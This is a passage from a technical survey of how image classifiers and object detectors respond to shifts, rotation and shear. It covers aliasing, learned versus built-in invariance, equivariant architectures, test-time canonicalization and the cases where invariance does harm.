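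The search should at least make detectors steady when a picture shifts slightly. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (Manfredi and Wang, 2020) tested this by placing each COCO picture on a black background in four positions, no more than one pixel apart in either direction. Manfredi and Wang then looked for the combinations of positions that gave the highest and lowest AP50 over the whole collection.

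Finding the worst case is harder for a detector than for a classifier, because AP depends on a ranking of the boxes from all the pictures together. The best position for one picture depends on the positions of the others, and there are too many combinations (4⁵⁰⁰⁰) to try them all. Manfredi and Wang went through the pictures one at a time, tried all four positions for each and kept the best, while leaving the other pictures in place. Further passes changed the result very little.

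| AP50 on COCO | Unshifted | Worst choice | Best choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

A one-pixel shift can thus change a detector's score by about as much as switching to a different detector. In a smaller test with 100 pictures, RetinaNet's gap was 6.2 points for shifts of up to one pixel and 21.5 points for shifts of up to 15 pixels.

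Two experiments suggest that the backbone contributes more to this gap than the step that places the boxes. CenterNet normally predicts objects on a grid four times coarser than the picture, so a shift can move an object from one grid cell to the next. Making the grid as fine as the picture reduced the gap only from 8.1 to 7.6 points. Adding anti-aliasing to Faster R-CNN's backbone reduced it from 6.4 to 4.6. (The study reports a similar drop for RetinaNet, from 5.1 to 3.4, but the best and worst scores it prints are 7.2 points apart, so one of those figures must be wrong.) A classifier with the same backbone would presumably share much of this weakness.

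It is also unclear from shifts which task is more sensitive, because Shifman and Weiss counted label changes rather than measuring lost accuracy, so their figures cannot be compared directly with a gap in AP50.

### Both tasks on the same unfamiliar poses

*OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) tested classification and detection on the same kinds of change, including pose. Its pictures show ten classes of rigid objects, such as cars, chairs and aeroplanes. Certain poses were kept out of the training pictures and used for testing, so it tests viewpoint rotation rather than image rotation. The main classifier and the detectors all had ResNet-50 backbones.

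*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with many more test pictures. It scored detectors by AP without a fixed threshold, whereas the first edition used AP50.

| Model and score | Familiar poses | Unfamiliar poses | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: ResNet-50, accuracy | 85.2 | 73.8 | 13% |
| 2021: Faster R-CNN, AP50 | 72.6 | 62.4 | 14% |
| 2023: ResNet-50, accuracy | 83.9 | 76.1 | 9% |
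| 2023: Faster R-CNN, AP | 40.6 | 30.4 | 25% |
| 2023: RetinaNet, AP | 43.9 | 33.4 | 24% |

The classifier and the detector lost nearly the same share of their scores in the first edition, but in the second, the detectors lost more than twice as much as the classifier. The stricter detection score could explain the difference, if unfamiliar poses make boxes less precise but the detector still finds the objects. But the test pictures also changed, and the classifier's loss fell from 13% to 9%, so comparing the two editions cannot isolate the effect of the score.

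The comparison also gives the classifier an advantage. It receives each object cropped to its true box, so it doesn't have to find the object and sees little of the background. In the 2021 results, unfamiliar surroundings reduced the classifier's accuracy by 8% and Faster R-CNN's AP50 by 51%, which suggests how much this advantage can matter. A tight crop could also help the classifier in a test of object rotation, because it would hide most of the mismatch between a tilted object and a level scene.

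Still, this is much better evidence than a comparison of unrelated studies. It suggests that detectors are about as sensitive to viewpoint rotation as classifiers at a lenient IoU threshold, and possibly more sensitive at strict ones.

### A fair test

A fair test of image rotation would use one backbone for both tasks and train it on the same pictures with the same augmentation. It would be worth running the test once with the backbone fixed, so that only the heads differ, and once with the backbone adjusted for each task, which is closer to how developers build these models. The classifier should receive each object with a wide margin around it, so that it has nearly as much context as the detector.

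Both models should then process the same pictures, rotated by the same angles and with the corners treated the same way. The pictures need object outlines, as in COCO, so the experimenters can draw a tight box at every angle. The comparison needs both random-case and worst-case results. Manfredi and Wang's method could find the worst AP, although each pass would require 155,000 AP calculations for 31 angles and 5,000 pictures.

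Scoring each object separately would be simpler and more informative. For every object and angle, the experimenters could record whether any sufficiently confident box overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.5, whether that box has the right label, and the IoU itself. They should also count false alarms, because a score based only on real objects would not include them.

A detector's label accuracy is not directly comparable with a classifier's, because the detector labels only the objects it finds, while the classifier has to label all of them. Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 upright objects and labels 810 of those correctly, then finds only 700 after rotation and labels 630 correctly. Its label accuracy is 90% both times, but the objects it still finds after rotation may be the easy ones.

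Experimenters can avoid this problem with two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. They replace the regions that the detector proposes with the true boxes, then take the highest-scoring class for each box, ignoring the "no object" score. Every object then gets a label from the same list of classes that the classifier uses.

If rotation reduced label accuracy equally in both models when the detector was given the true boxes, any further loss in the detector's normal use would have to come from finding objects, placing boxes or setting confidence values. If the detector still lost more accuracy than the classifier with the true boxes, the cause would be how it uses the features or how detection training had changed them. The same procedure would work for shear, with a range of shear factors instead of angles.

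## Where learned invariance stops

Ordinary classifiers and detectors have no built-in invariance to rotation or shear, so they must learn any invariance from training. What they learn might hold only for the range of angles in the training data, for images similar to the training images, for particular classes, or for the dataset they were trained on. Researchers have tested all four limits and disagree about how much invariance remains beyond them.

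### What convolution supplies

Convolution does not make a network invariant to rotation, because the filters keep their orientation, but shifts should have little effect on the network's output. If a network averages its final responses over all positions, moving the object should not change the average.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, moving or resizing each picture by one pixel. With ordinary crops, a one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label for 6% or 14% of the pictures, depending on which software library supplied the trained network. When the pictures were shrunk and placed on a black background, the figures were 20% and 29%.

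The cause is subsampling. To save computation, many layers keep only some of their responses, such as every second one. By its last layer, InceptionResNetV2 keeps one position in 60 along each axis, so only one shift in 3,600 moves the picture by a multiple of 60 pixels along both axes. Any other shift changes which responses the network keeps, which causes errors called aliasing. These errors build up with depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the features of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the predicted labels, and the share rose for later layers.

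The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it. Azulay and Weiss give a small example of why this only partly works in a neural network. A row of seven pixels contains one bright spot, which then moves one place to the left:

| Step | Spot at position 4 | Spot at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
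| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 (total 8) | 1 6 1 0 (total 8) |
| Values below 5 set to zero | 0 0 0 0 (total 0) | 0 6 0 0 (total 6) |

Without the blur, subsampling would lose the spot at position 4. The blur makes the totals equal, but they differ again after the next step, which resembles the thresholds inside a real network. ImageNet networks with added blurring still changed their label for about 15% of the shrunken pictures after a one-pixel shift. A small network without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as the ordinary version (around 80%), but this design takes too much computation for large pictures.

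Augmentation cannot fully teach a network to blur. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) point out in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* that ResNets subsample some shortcut connections with filters one pixel wide. These filters cannot mix neighbouring values, so no training can turn them into a blur. Adding fixed blurring filters at such points, together with augmentation, improved a ResNet-50's results on all 15 kinds of image corruption in a standard test. The test includes noise and fog but not rotation.

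Aliasing matters for rotation and shear because they move each part of an object by a different amount, and each part can land between the positions that the network keeps when it downsamples. Removing aliasing would correct only the errors caused by these shifts, because a filter for vertical edges would still fail to respond to tilted ones.

### The range of transformations

Training a network on one transformation does little to make it invariant to others. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) pasted cut-out photographs of objects onto nature scenes and trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of 18 transformations, including rotation, shear, blurring and changes of colour. They measured sensitivity, the distance between a network's features for two transformed versions of one picture, divided by the average distance between its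 features for two random pictures. A score of 0 means complete invariance, and a score of 1 means the features of the two versions differ as much as those of two random pictures do on average.

On average, the networks scored 0.14 for the alteration used in their training and 0.40 for the other 17. Networks trained without any alterations scored 0.39, so training on one alteration did not, on average, help with the others. It may still help with some of them. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, for example, random cropping made ResNet-50 more robust to rotation.

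Learned invariance depends on the strength of a transformation as well as its kind. Azulay and Weiss trained one CIFAR-10 network on shrunken, shifted images and another on enlarged, cropped ones. Each network's predictions became more stable under one-pixel shifts, but mainly for images of the sizes it had trained on. The experiment varied size rather than angle, so it is indirect evidence about rotation, but it suggests that training on images within 30° of upright may not make predictions stable at 90°.

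### Pictures unlike the training pictures

Training a network on random crops puts each picture at many positions, but does not make the network invariant to shifts in general. Azulay and Weiss explain this by distinguishing full from partial invariance. A fully invariant classifier gives the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy, even pure noise, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns similar to those in its training set. Partial invariance is enough to reduce the training loss to zero, so nothing in training pushes the network toward full invariance.

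Many possible views of an object are rare or missing in ImageNet. Its pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are almost all close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. To test the effect of such gaps, Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 new pictures, cropped as in training, and scored them by how closely their features matched those of their ten nearest training pictures. A one-pixel shift changed the predicted label for nearly 30% of the least typical pictures, but almost never for the most typical.

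The class probabilities also changed more for atypical pictures. These pictures may be harder to classify, and a slight disturbance is enough to swap two classes with almost the same probability, but such near-ties alone would not explain the larger changes in probability. A network's confidence on a picture predicted how stable other networks' predictions would be on it, but similarity to the training pictures predicted this better.

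This account may explain why augmentation helped so unevenly in Engstrom and colleagues' study, raising worst-case accuracy greatly on MNIST but by less than 2 percentage points on ImageNet. A new handwritten 4 nearly always resembles many 4s in the training set, so the invariance learned around those examples extends to it, but a new photograph of a terrier in a crowded street may not resemble any training image. The explanation is probably incomplete, because augmentation also made the ImageNet network less accurate on unmodified images, which suggests the network lacked enough capacity or training time to learn all the rotated versions.

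### From common classes to rare ones

Many datasets have thousands of pictures of some classes and only a few of others. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether the invariance a network learns on common classes carries over to rare ones. They studied changes that affect every class in the same way, such as different lighting or backgrounds. The networks were much less invariant to these changes on the rare classes, even when the training procedure compensated for the imbalance.

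Their remedy is a generative model that learns the changes from the whole dataset and applies them to pictures of the rare classes. This improved classification on several imbalanced datasets. Rotation and shear don't require such a model, because a program can apply them to the rare pictures directly. But if a class has five photographs, augmentation only produces altered copies of those five. A new picture of that class may resemble none of them, so learned invariance may stop at rare classes partly for the same reason it stops at unfamiliar pictures.

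*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) develops a theory of when a network can learn a symmetry from some classes and extend it to others. The theory uses kernels. A kernel k measures how similar two pictures are, and a kernel classifier scores a new picture x by comparing it with every training picture:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

The weights a_i come from training, and for two classes the sign of the score decides the label. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this, with a kernel that depends on their architecture.

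Suppose the training set shows mugs at every multiple of 45° but teapots at every multiple except 90°. Nothing in the formula extends the pattern from mugs to teapots. For a new teapot at 90°, the training teapots at 45° and 135° provide most of the support for the correct label, while the training mug at 90° counts against it. If the weights are equal in size and the similarities are 0.3 for each teapot and 0.7 for the mug, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the classifier predicts "mug". If the two training teapots were closer in angle to the new one, with similarities of 0.5, the score would be +0.3 and the prediction would be correct.

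The classifier therefore recognizes the missing view only if it is similar enough to other views of its own class. Training on mugs at 90° can even do harm, because a sideways teapot may then resemble the sideways mugs more than the upright teapots. An architecture with rotation built in changes the kernel, so that a teapot at 90° is as similar to an upright teapot as the upright teapot is to itself. Real networks have finite width and adjust their features during training, so they may do better than a fixed kernel.

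### From one dataset to another

A 90° rotation works the same way on a picture of a shoe as on a picture of a digit. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) tested whether networks can use this fact. Lyle trained fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, on either MNIST digits or FashionMNIST clothing, with copies of each picture at all four multiples of 90°. Lyle then measured how much the outputs varied when a test picture was turned through the same four positions.

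The outputs varied less on new pictures from the training dataset than on pictures from the other dataset, where the variation could even increase as training continued. Pixel interpolation cannot be the cause when the rotations are quarter turns. Lyle suggests that the networks can handle pictures that fall between training pictures but have trouble with pictures outside that range, and that training on clothing covers a wider range because clothing is more varied than digits.

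A linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, would pass this test perfectly. If the training set contains all four turns of every picture, turning the pattern of weights by 90° leaves the average loss unchanged. If only one pattern gives the lowest loss, it must therefore look the same after a quarter turn, so the model is invariant on every picture. Lyle's proof of this does not extend to networks with nonlinear layers, which can instead memorize the invariance for individual pictures.

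Kvinge and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with convolutional networks. They trained ten on MNIST digits at random angles, and ten more whose architecture was designed for 45° turns. All twenty classified over 98% of the test digits correctly. The researchers then turned corrupted pictures and pictures from different datasets by 45°, and measured how much the features changed relative to the usual distance between two pictures. The features changed much less in the ordinary trained networks than in untrained ones. The special architecture reduced the change further, but by much less than training had.

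Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance generalizes mildly. They also warn against reading too much into steady outputs. When they compared the final probabilities instead of the features, the untrained networks looked the most invariant, probably because they produce nearly the same probabilities for every image.

Speicher and colleagues' figures help to reconcile the two conclusions. They tested their networks on objects from the training set, on new objects, on CIFAR photographs and on random patterns of pixels. In the table, the reduction is the share of sensitivity that training removed:

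| Test pictures | Sensitivity without altered training pictures | Sensitivity after training on the tested alteration | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from training | 0.39 | 0.14 | 64% |
| New objects | 0.42 | 0.15 | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 22% |
| Random patterns | 0.68 | 0.57 | 16% |

Training on the alteration helped fully with new objects in the same style of picture, but only about a quarter to a third of the benefit remained on other kinds of picture. The trained network is less sensitive to the alteration everywhere than a network that never trained on it, so its invariance is partly general. But it is more than twice as sensitive on CIFAR as on familiar pictures, so its invariance works best near the training data. Kvinge and colleagues mostly compare networks that trained on the alteration with networks that didn't, while Azulay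 and Weiss, as well as Lyle, compare a trained network's performance on familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

The four studies also measure different things. Azulay and Weiss count changed labels, Lyle measures variation in the outputs, and the other two measure distances between features, which can change without affecting the label. The CIFAR averages in the table also vary by about 0.2 in either direction. They cover all 18 alterations, so they give no separate figure for rotation or shear.

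The good result for new objects came from image rotation, which moves the pixels of every object in the same way. Alcorn and colleagues got a seemingly conflicting result with viewpoint rotation. They found that training on unusual poses of some objects hardly helped with others from the same classes. Seeing a school bus from below teaches a classifier little about the underside of a different vehicle.

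Invariance can also carry over better when the model has to represent the angle explicitly. In *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation*, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Their autoencoder stores the content and the angle of rotation separately. After training on the digits 0 to 4, it could match pictures of the digits 5 to 9 with their rotated copies. It also worked when trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST, and vice versa. Lyle's networks did poorly on these datasets, but this task was easier in one respect, because the model only had to judge whether two pictures showed the same item.

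### Invariance to the smallest rotations

Most of these tests compare a picture with a version turned by a fixed angle. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) instead measures how fast the output starts to change as the picture begins to turn. For a classifier f and a rotation R by an angle θ, the Lie derivative is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{d\theta}\, f(R_\theta x)\Big|_{\theta=0} .$$

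If the output should rotate with the image, the calculation rotates the output back by the same angle before taking the derivative. The local equivariance error is the size of this derivative, averaged over a dataset and scaled by the size of the output. The same definition works for shear, with k in place of θ.

The measure can show which layers cause the trouble. For a network with two layers, where f₁ comes first and f₂ second, the chain rule of calculus gives

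$$\mathcal{L}(f_2 \circ f_1)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f_2)(f_1(x)) + J_{f_2}\,(\mathcal{L}f_1)(x) .$$

The matrix J describes how small changes in the second layer's input affect its output. The total error is therefore the error the second layer introduces plus the first layer's error after it has passed through the second. The error in longer networks splits up in the same way.

A low local error does not guarantee invariance to large rotations. The total change is the sum of all the small changes along the way:

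$$f(R_\theta x) - f(x) = \int_0^\theta \mathcal{L}f(R_s x)\, ds$$

For a 90° turn, this includes the derivative at 30°, 45° and every other angle in between. A dataset of upright photographs can be used to measure the derivative only at the start of the turn. If the network is stable on upright pictures but unstable on tilted ones, the average over that dataset won't show the instability.

### Building the symmetry in

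A group-equivariant network avoids the need to learn rotation by applying each filter in several orientations. Take a patch of four pixels with a brightness of 5 on the left and 1 on the right. A filter adds the two left pixels and subtracts the two right ones, and three more copies of it do the same for the bottom, right and top. The layer sets negative results to zero:

| Brighter side that the filter detects | Left | Bottom | Right | Top |
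|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a 90° counter-clockwise turn | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The turn moves the response from one copy of the filter to the next without changing its size. The same holds for a whole picture. Write y(p, r) for the response at position p of the filter turned by the angle r. If the picture turns by s, the new responses are

$$y'(p, r) = y(R_s^{-1}p,\; r - s) ,$$

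so each map of responses turns with the picture and takes the place of the next one. Later layers preserve this order, and the last one takes the average or the maximum over all positions and orientations. The result is invariant to quarter turns for every picture, including pictures unlike anything in the training set.

Subsampling can break even this. If a layer keeps positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 in a row of eight, a half turn moves their contents to positions 8, 6, 4 and 2, which the layer discards. A row of seven does not have this problem, so designers have to choose image sizes carefully.

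Other angles are harder because a filter turned by 45° no longer fits the pixel grid, so the program has to interpolate. In Kvinge and colleagues' networks for 45° turns, the features became less equivariant with each block of layers. They suspect that interpolation errors add up. The network is also designed only for a fixed set of angles, and a 20° turn falls between them. Adding orientations narrows the gaps but takes more computation, as with the 16 rotated copies in Shibata and colleagues' feature pooling.

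Shear is a worse fit. Four quarter turns bring a picture back to where it started, so four copies of a filter are a complete set. Repeating a shear of 0.3 gives 0.6, then 0.9, and never returns to the start, so any finite set of sheared filters has an end where the pattern breaks off. Shears in two directions also produce rotations:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -\tan\frac{\theta}{2} \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \sin\theta & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -\tan\frac{\theta}{2} \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

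Any rotation can be built from horizontal and vertical shears. A 10° rotation, for example, is a horizontal shear of −0.087, followed by a vertical shear of 0.174 and another horizontal shear of −0.087. A network that was exactly invariant to both kinds of shear would therefore be invariant to all rotations.

### Turning the picture upright first

Another approach leaves the network alone and changes the picture. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, present FoCAL, a program that tries several versions of a picture and passes the most typical one to the classifier. For rotation, it tries eight angles, 45° apart, and chooses

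$$t^* = \arg\min_{t}\; E(tx) ,$$

where t is one of the rotations and E is a score that is low for typical pictures. Two existing models supply the score. CLIP's part is low when one class matches the picture much better than the average class does. The image generator Stable Diffusion contributes the error it makes when it tries to identify noise added to the picture, which tends to be smaller for familiar-looking pictures.

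If the picture is rotated by 45° before the search, the program gets the same eight versions in a different order and picks the same one, so the classifier receives an identical picture, apart from resampling. Rotating the picture by 20° gives a different set, in which no version is exactly upright. When the angle can take any value, FoCAL can use a search method that typically needs 50 to 100 tries.

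The program might still consistently choose an upside-down version that the classifier cannot recognize. The method depends on at least one version looking like the classifier's training pictures, and on the program using the score to identify it.

FoCAL matched or beat an earlier method that trains a network to straighten pictures. It was up to 11 points more accurate with CLIP on ImageNet, which the earlier method had not trained on. It had little advantage over plain augmentation. A small ResNet scored 72.0% on CIFAR-10 pictures in the eight orientations with augmentation, 72.1% with FoCAL and 73.2% with both. FoCAL's benefit is that it works on networks that are too expensive to retrain.

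The search also works for viewpoint rotation if another model generates the unseen sides of the object. On 3D models of everyday objects, this raised accuracy from 12% to 62% for the most difficult viewpoints. The main experiments do not include shear, but a similar search by Schmidt and Stober does.

The method scores every version separately, which multiplies the computation for each picture. Estimating the angle directly with a network takes less computation. The best such network in Woehrer's comparison had an average error of 3.76° on COCO photographs at arbitrary angles, compared with 6.09° for the strongest earlier model on the same pictures. Straightening a picture with such an estimate would remove large rotations but leave a small random tilt, which can still cause errors.

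### Training on consistent evidence

A network may still label a transformed picture correctly but base the label on a different part of it, such as the road instead of the motorcycle. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, try to prevent this with attribution regularisation. An attribution method identifies the parts of a picture that a prediction depends on. Theirs divides the picture into 16 regions and selects the most useful ones until those alone give a confident prediction. Further training penalises the network if it does not favour the corresponding regions, in the same order, in a transformed copy.

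| Accuracy on ImageNet | Untouched | Rotated | Affine warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 67.7% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50 with the new training | 80.2% | 68.3% | 78.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 75.4% | 80.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B with the new training | 83.5% | 75.2% | 80.8% |

The gains from the new training are small. Rotation lowered the original ResNet-50's score by almost 13 points, and the new training recovered 0.7 of them. ConvNeXt-B became slightly worse on rotated pictures. Both networks improved under affine warping, which can include shear.

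For ViT-B, a vision transformer, the overlap between the image regions important to its prediction before and after a horizontal flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jiao and colleagues also state that the method helps ViT-B under every geometric transformation they tried, but the table they cite for this covers other benchmarks.

### When invariance does harm

A classifier with full rotation invariance could not distinguish a 6 from a 9. Neither could one with exact invariance to even tiny rotations, such as 1°, because 180 of these rotations turn a 6 into a 9 and the label would stay the same at every step. If a classifier does distinguish the two digits, its label must change somewhere along the way, so its invariance can only be partial.

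*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Augerino, a method that learns how much rotation to allow. During training, it rotates each picture by a random angle between −θ and θ and adjusts θ along with the network's weights. The training loss includes a small reward for a larger θ, so θ grows until the rotations start to cause errors. The same method can learn ranges for shear and scaling.

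On digits turned to every angle, Augerino learned invariance to nearly the full circle of rotations and reached 98.9% accuracy. A second dataset showed two video-game characters, each within 45° of upright or upside down, and the label depended on both the character and its orientation. Augerino learned a range of about 45° in either direction. The third task was to predict the angle of a rotated face, and the trained model's predictions changed with the angle as they should. A network with full rotation invariance built in failed on both the characters and the faces because it could not tell the orientations apart.

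One range for all classes can still be a poor compromise. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021), Mahan, Kvinge and Doster gave each class its own range. They rotated the digits 6 and 9 by up to 45° and the others by any angle. Augerino learned a shared range of about 119° in either direction, which is too wide for a 6, and reached 96.9% accuracy. Separate ranges raised this to 97.5%. When they rotated every digit by at most 60°, the shared range did slightly better (98.6% against 98.2%), so separate ranges help only if the classes differ in how far they rotate.

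Shear can change the correct label, as rotation does when it turns a 6 into a 9. Even a slight shear turns a rectangle into a parallelogram without right angles, so a classifier that has to tell these shapes apart should not be invariant to shear at all.

Learning invariance for one task can also make a network's features less useful for another. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 pictures and trained a network to classify the pictures regardless of the objects. They then kept its features fixed and trained a new output layer to identify the objects. This layer was right only 15% of the time, compared with 56% when the features came from a network trained on the same pictures without the objects. Similarly, a backbone trained to ignore rotation may lose the angle information that a detector needs to predict tilted boxes.
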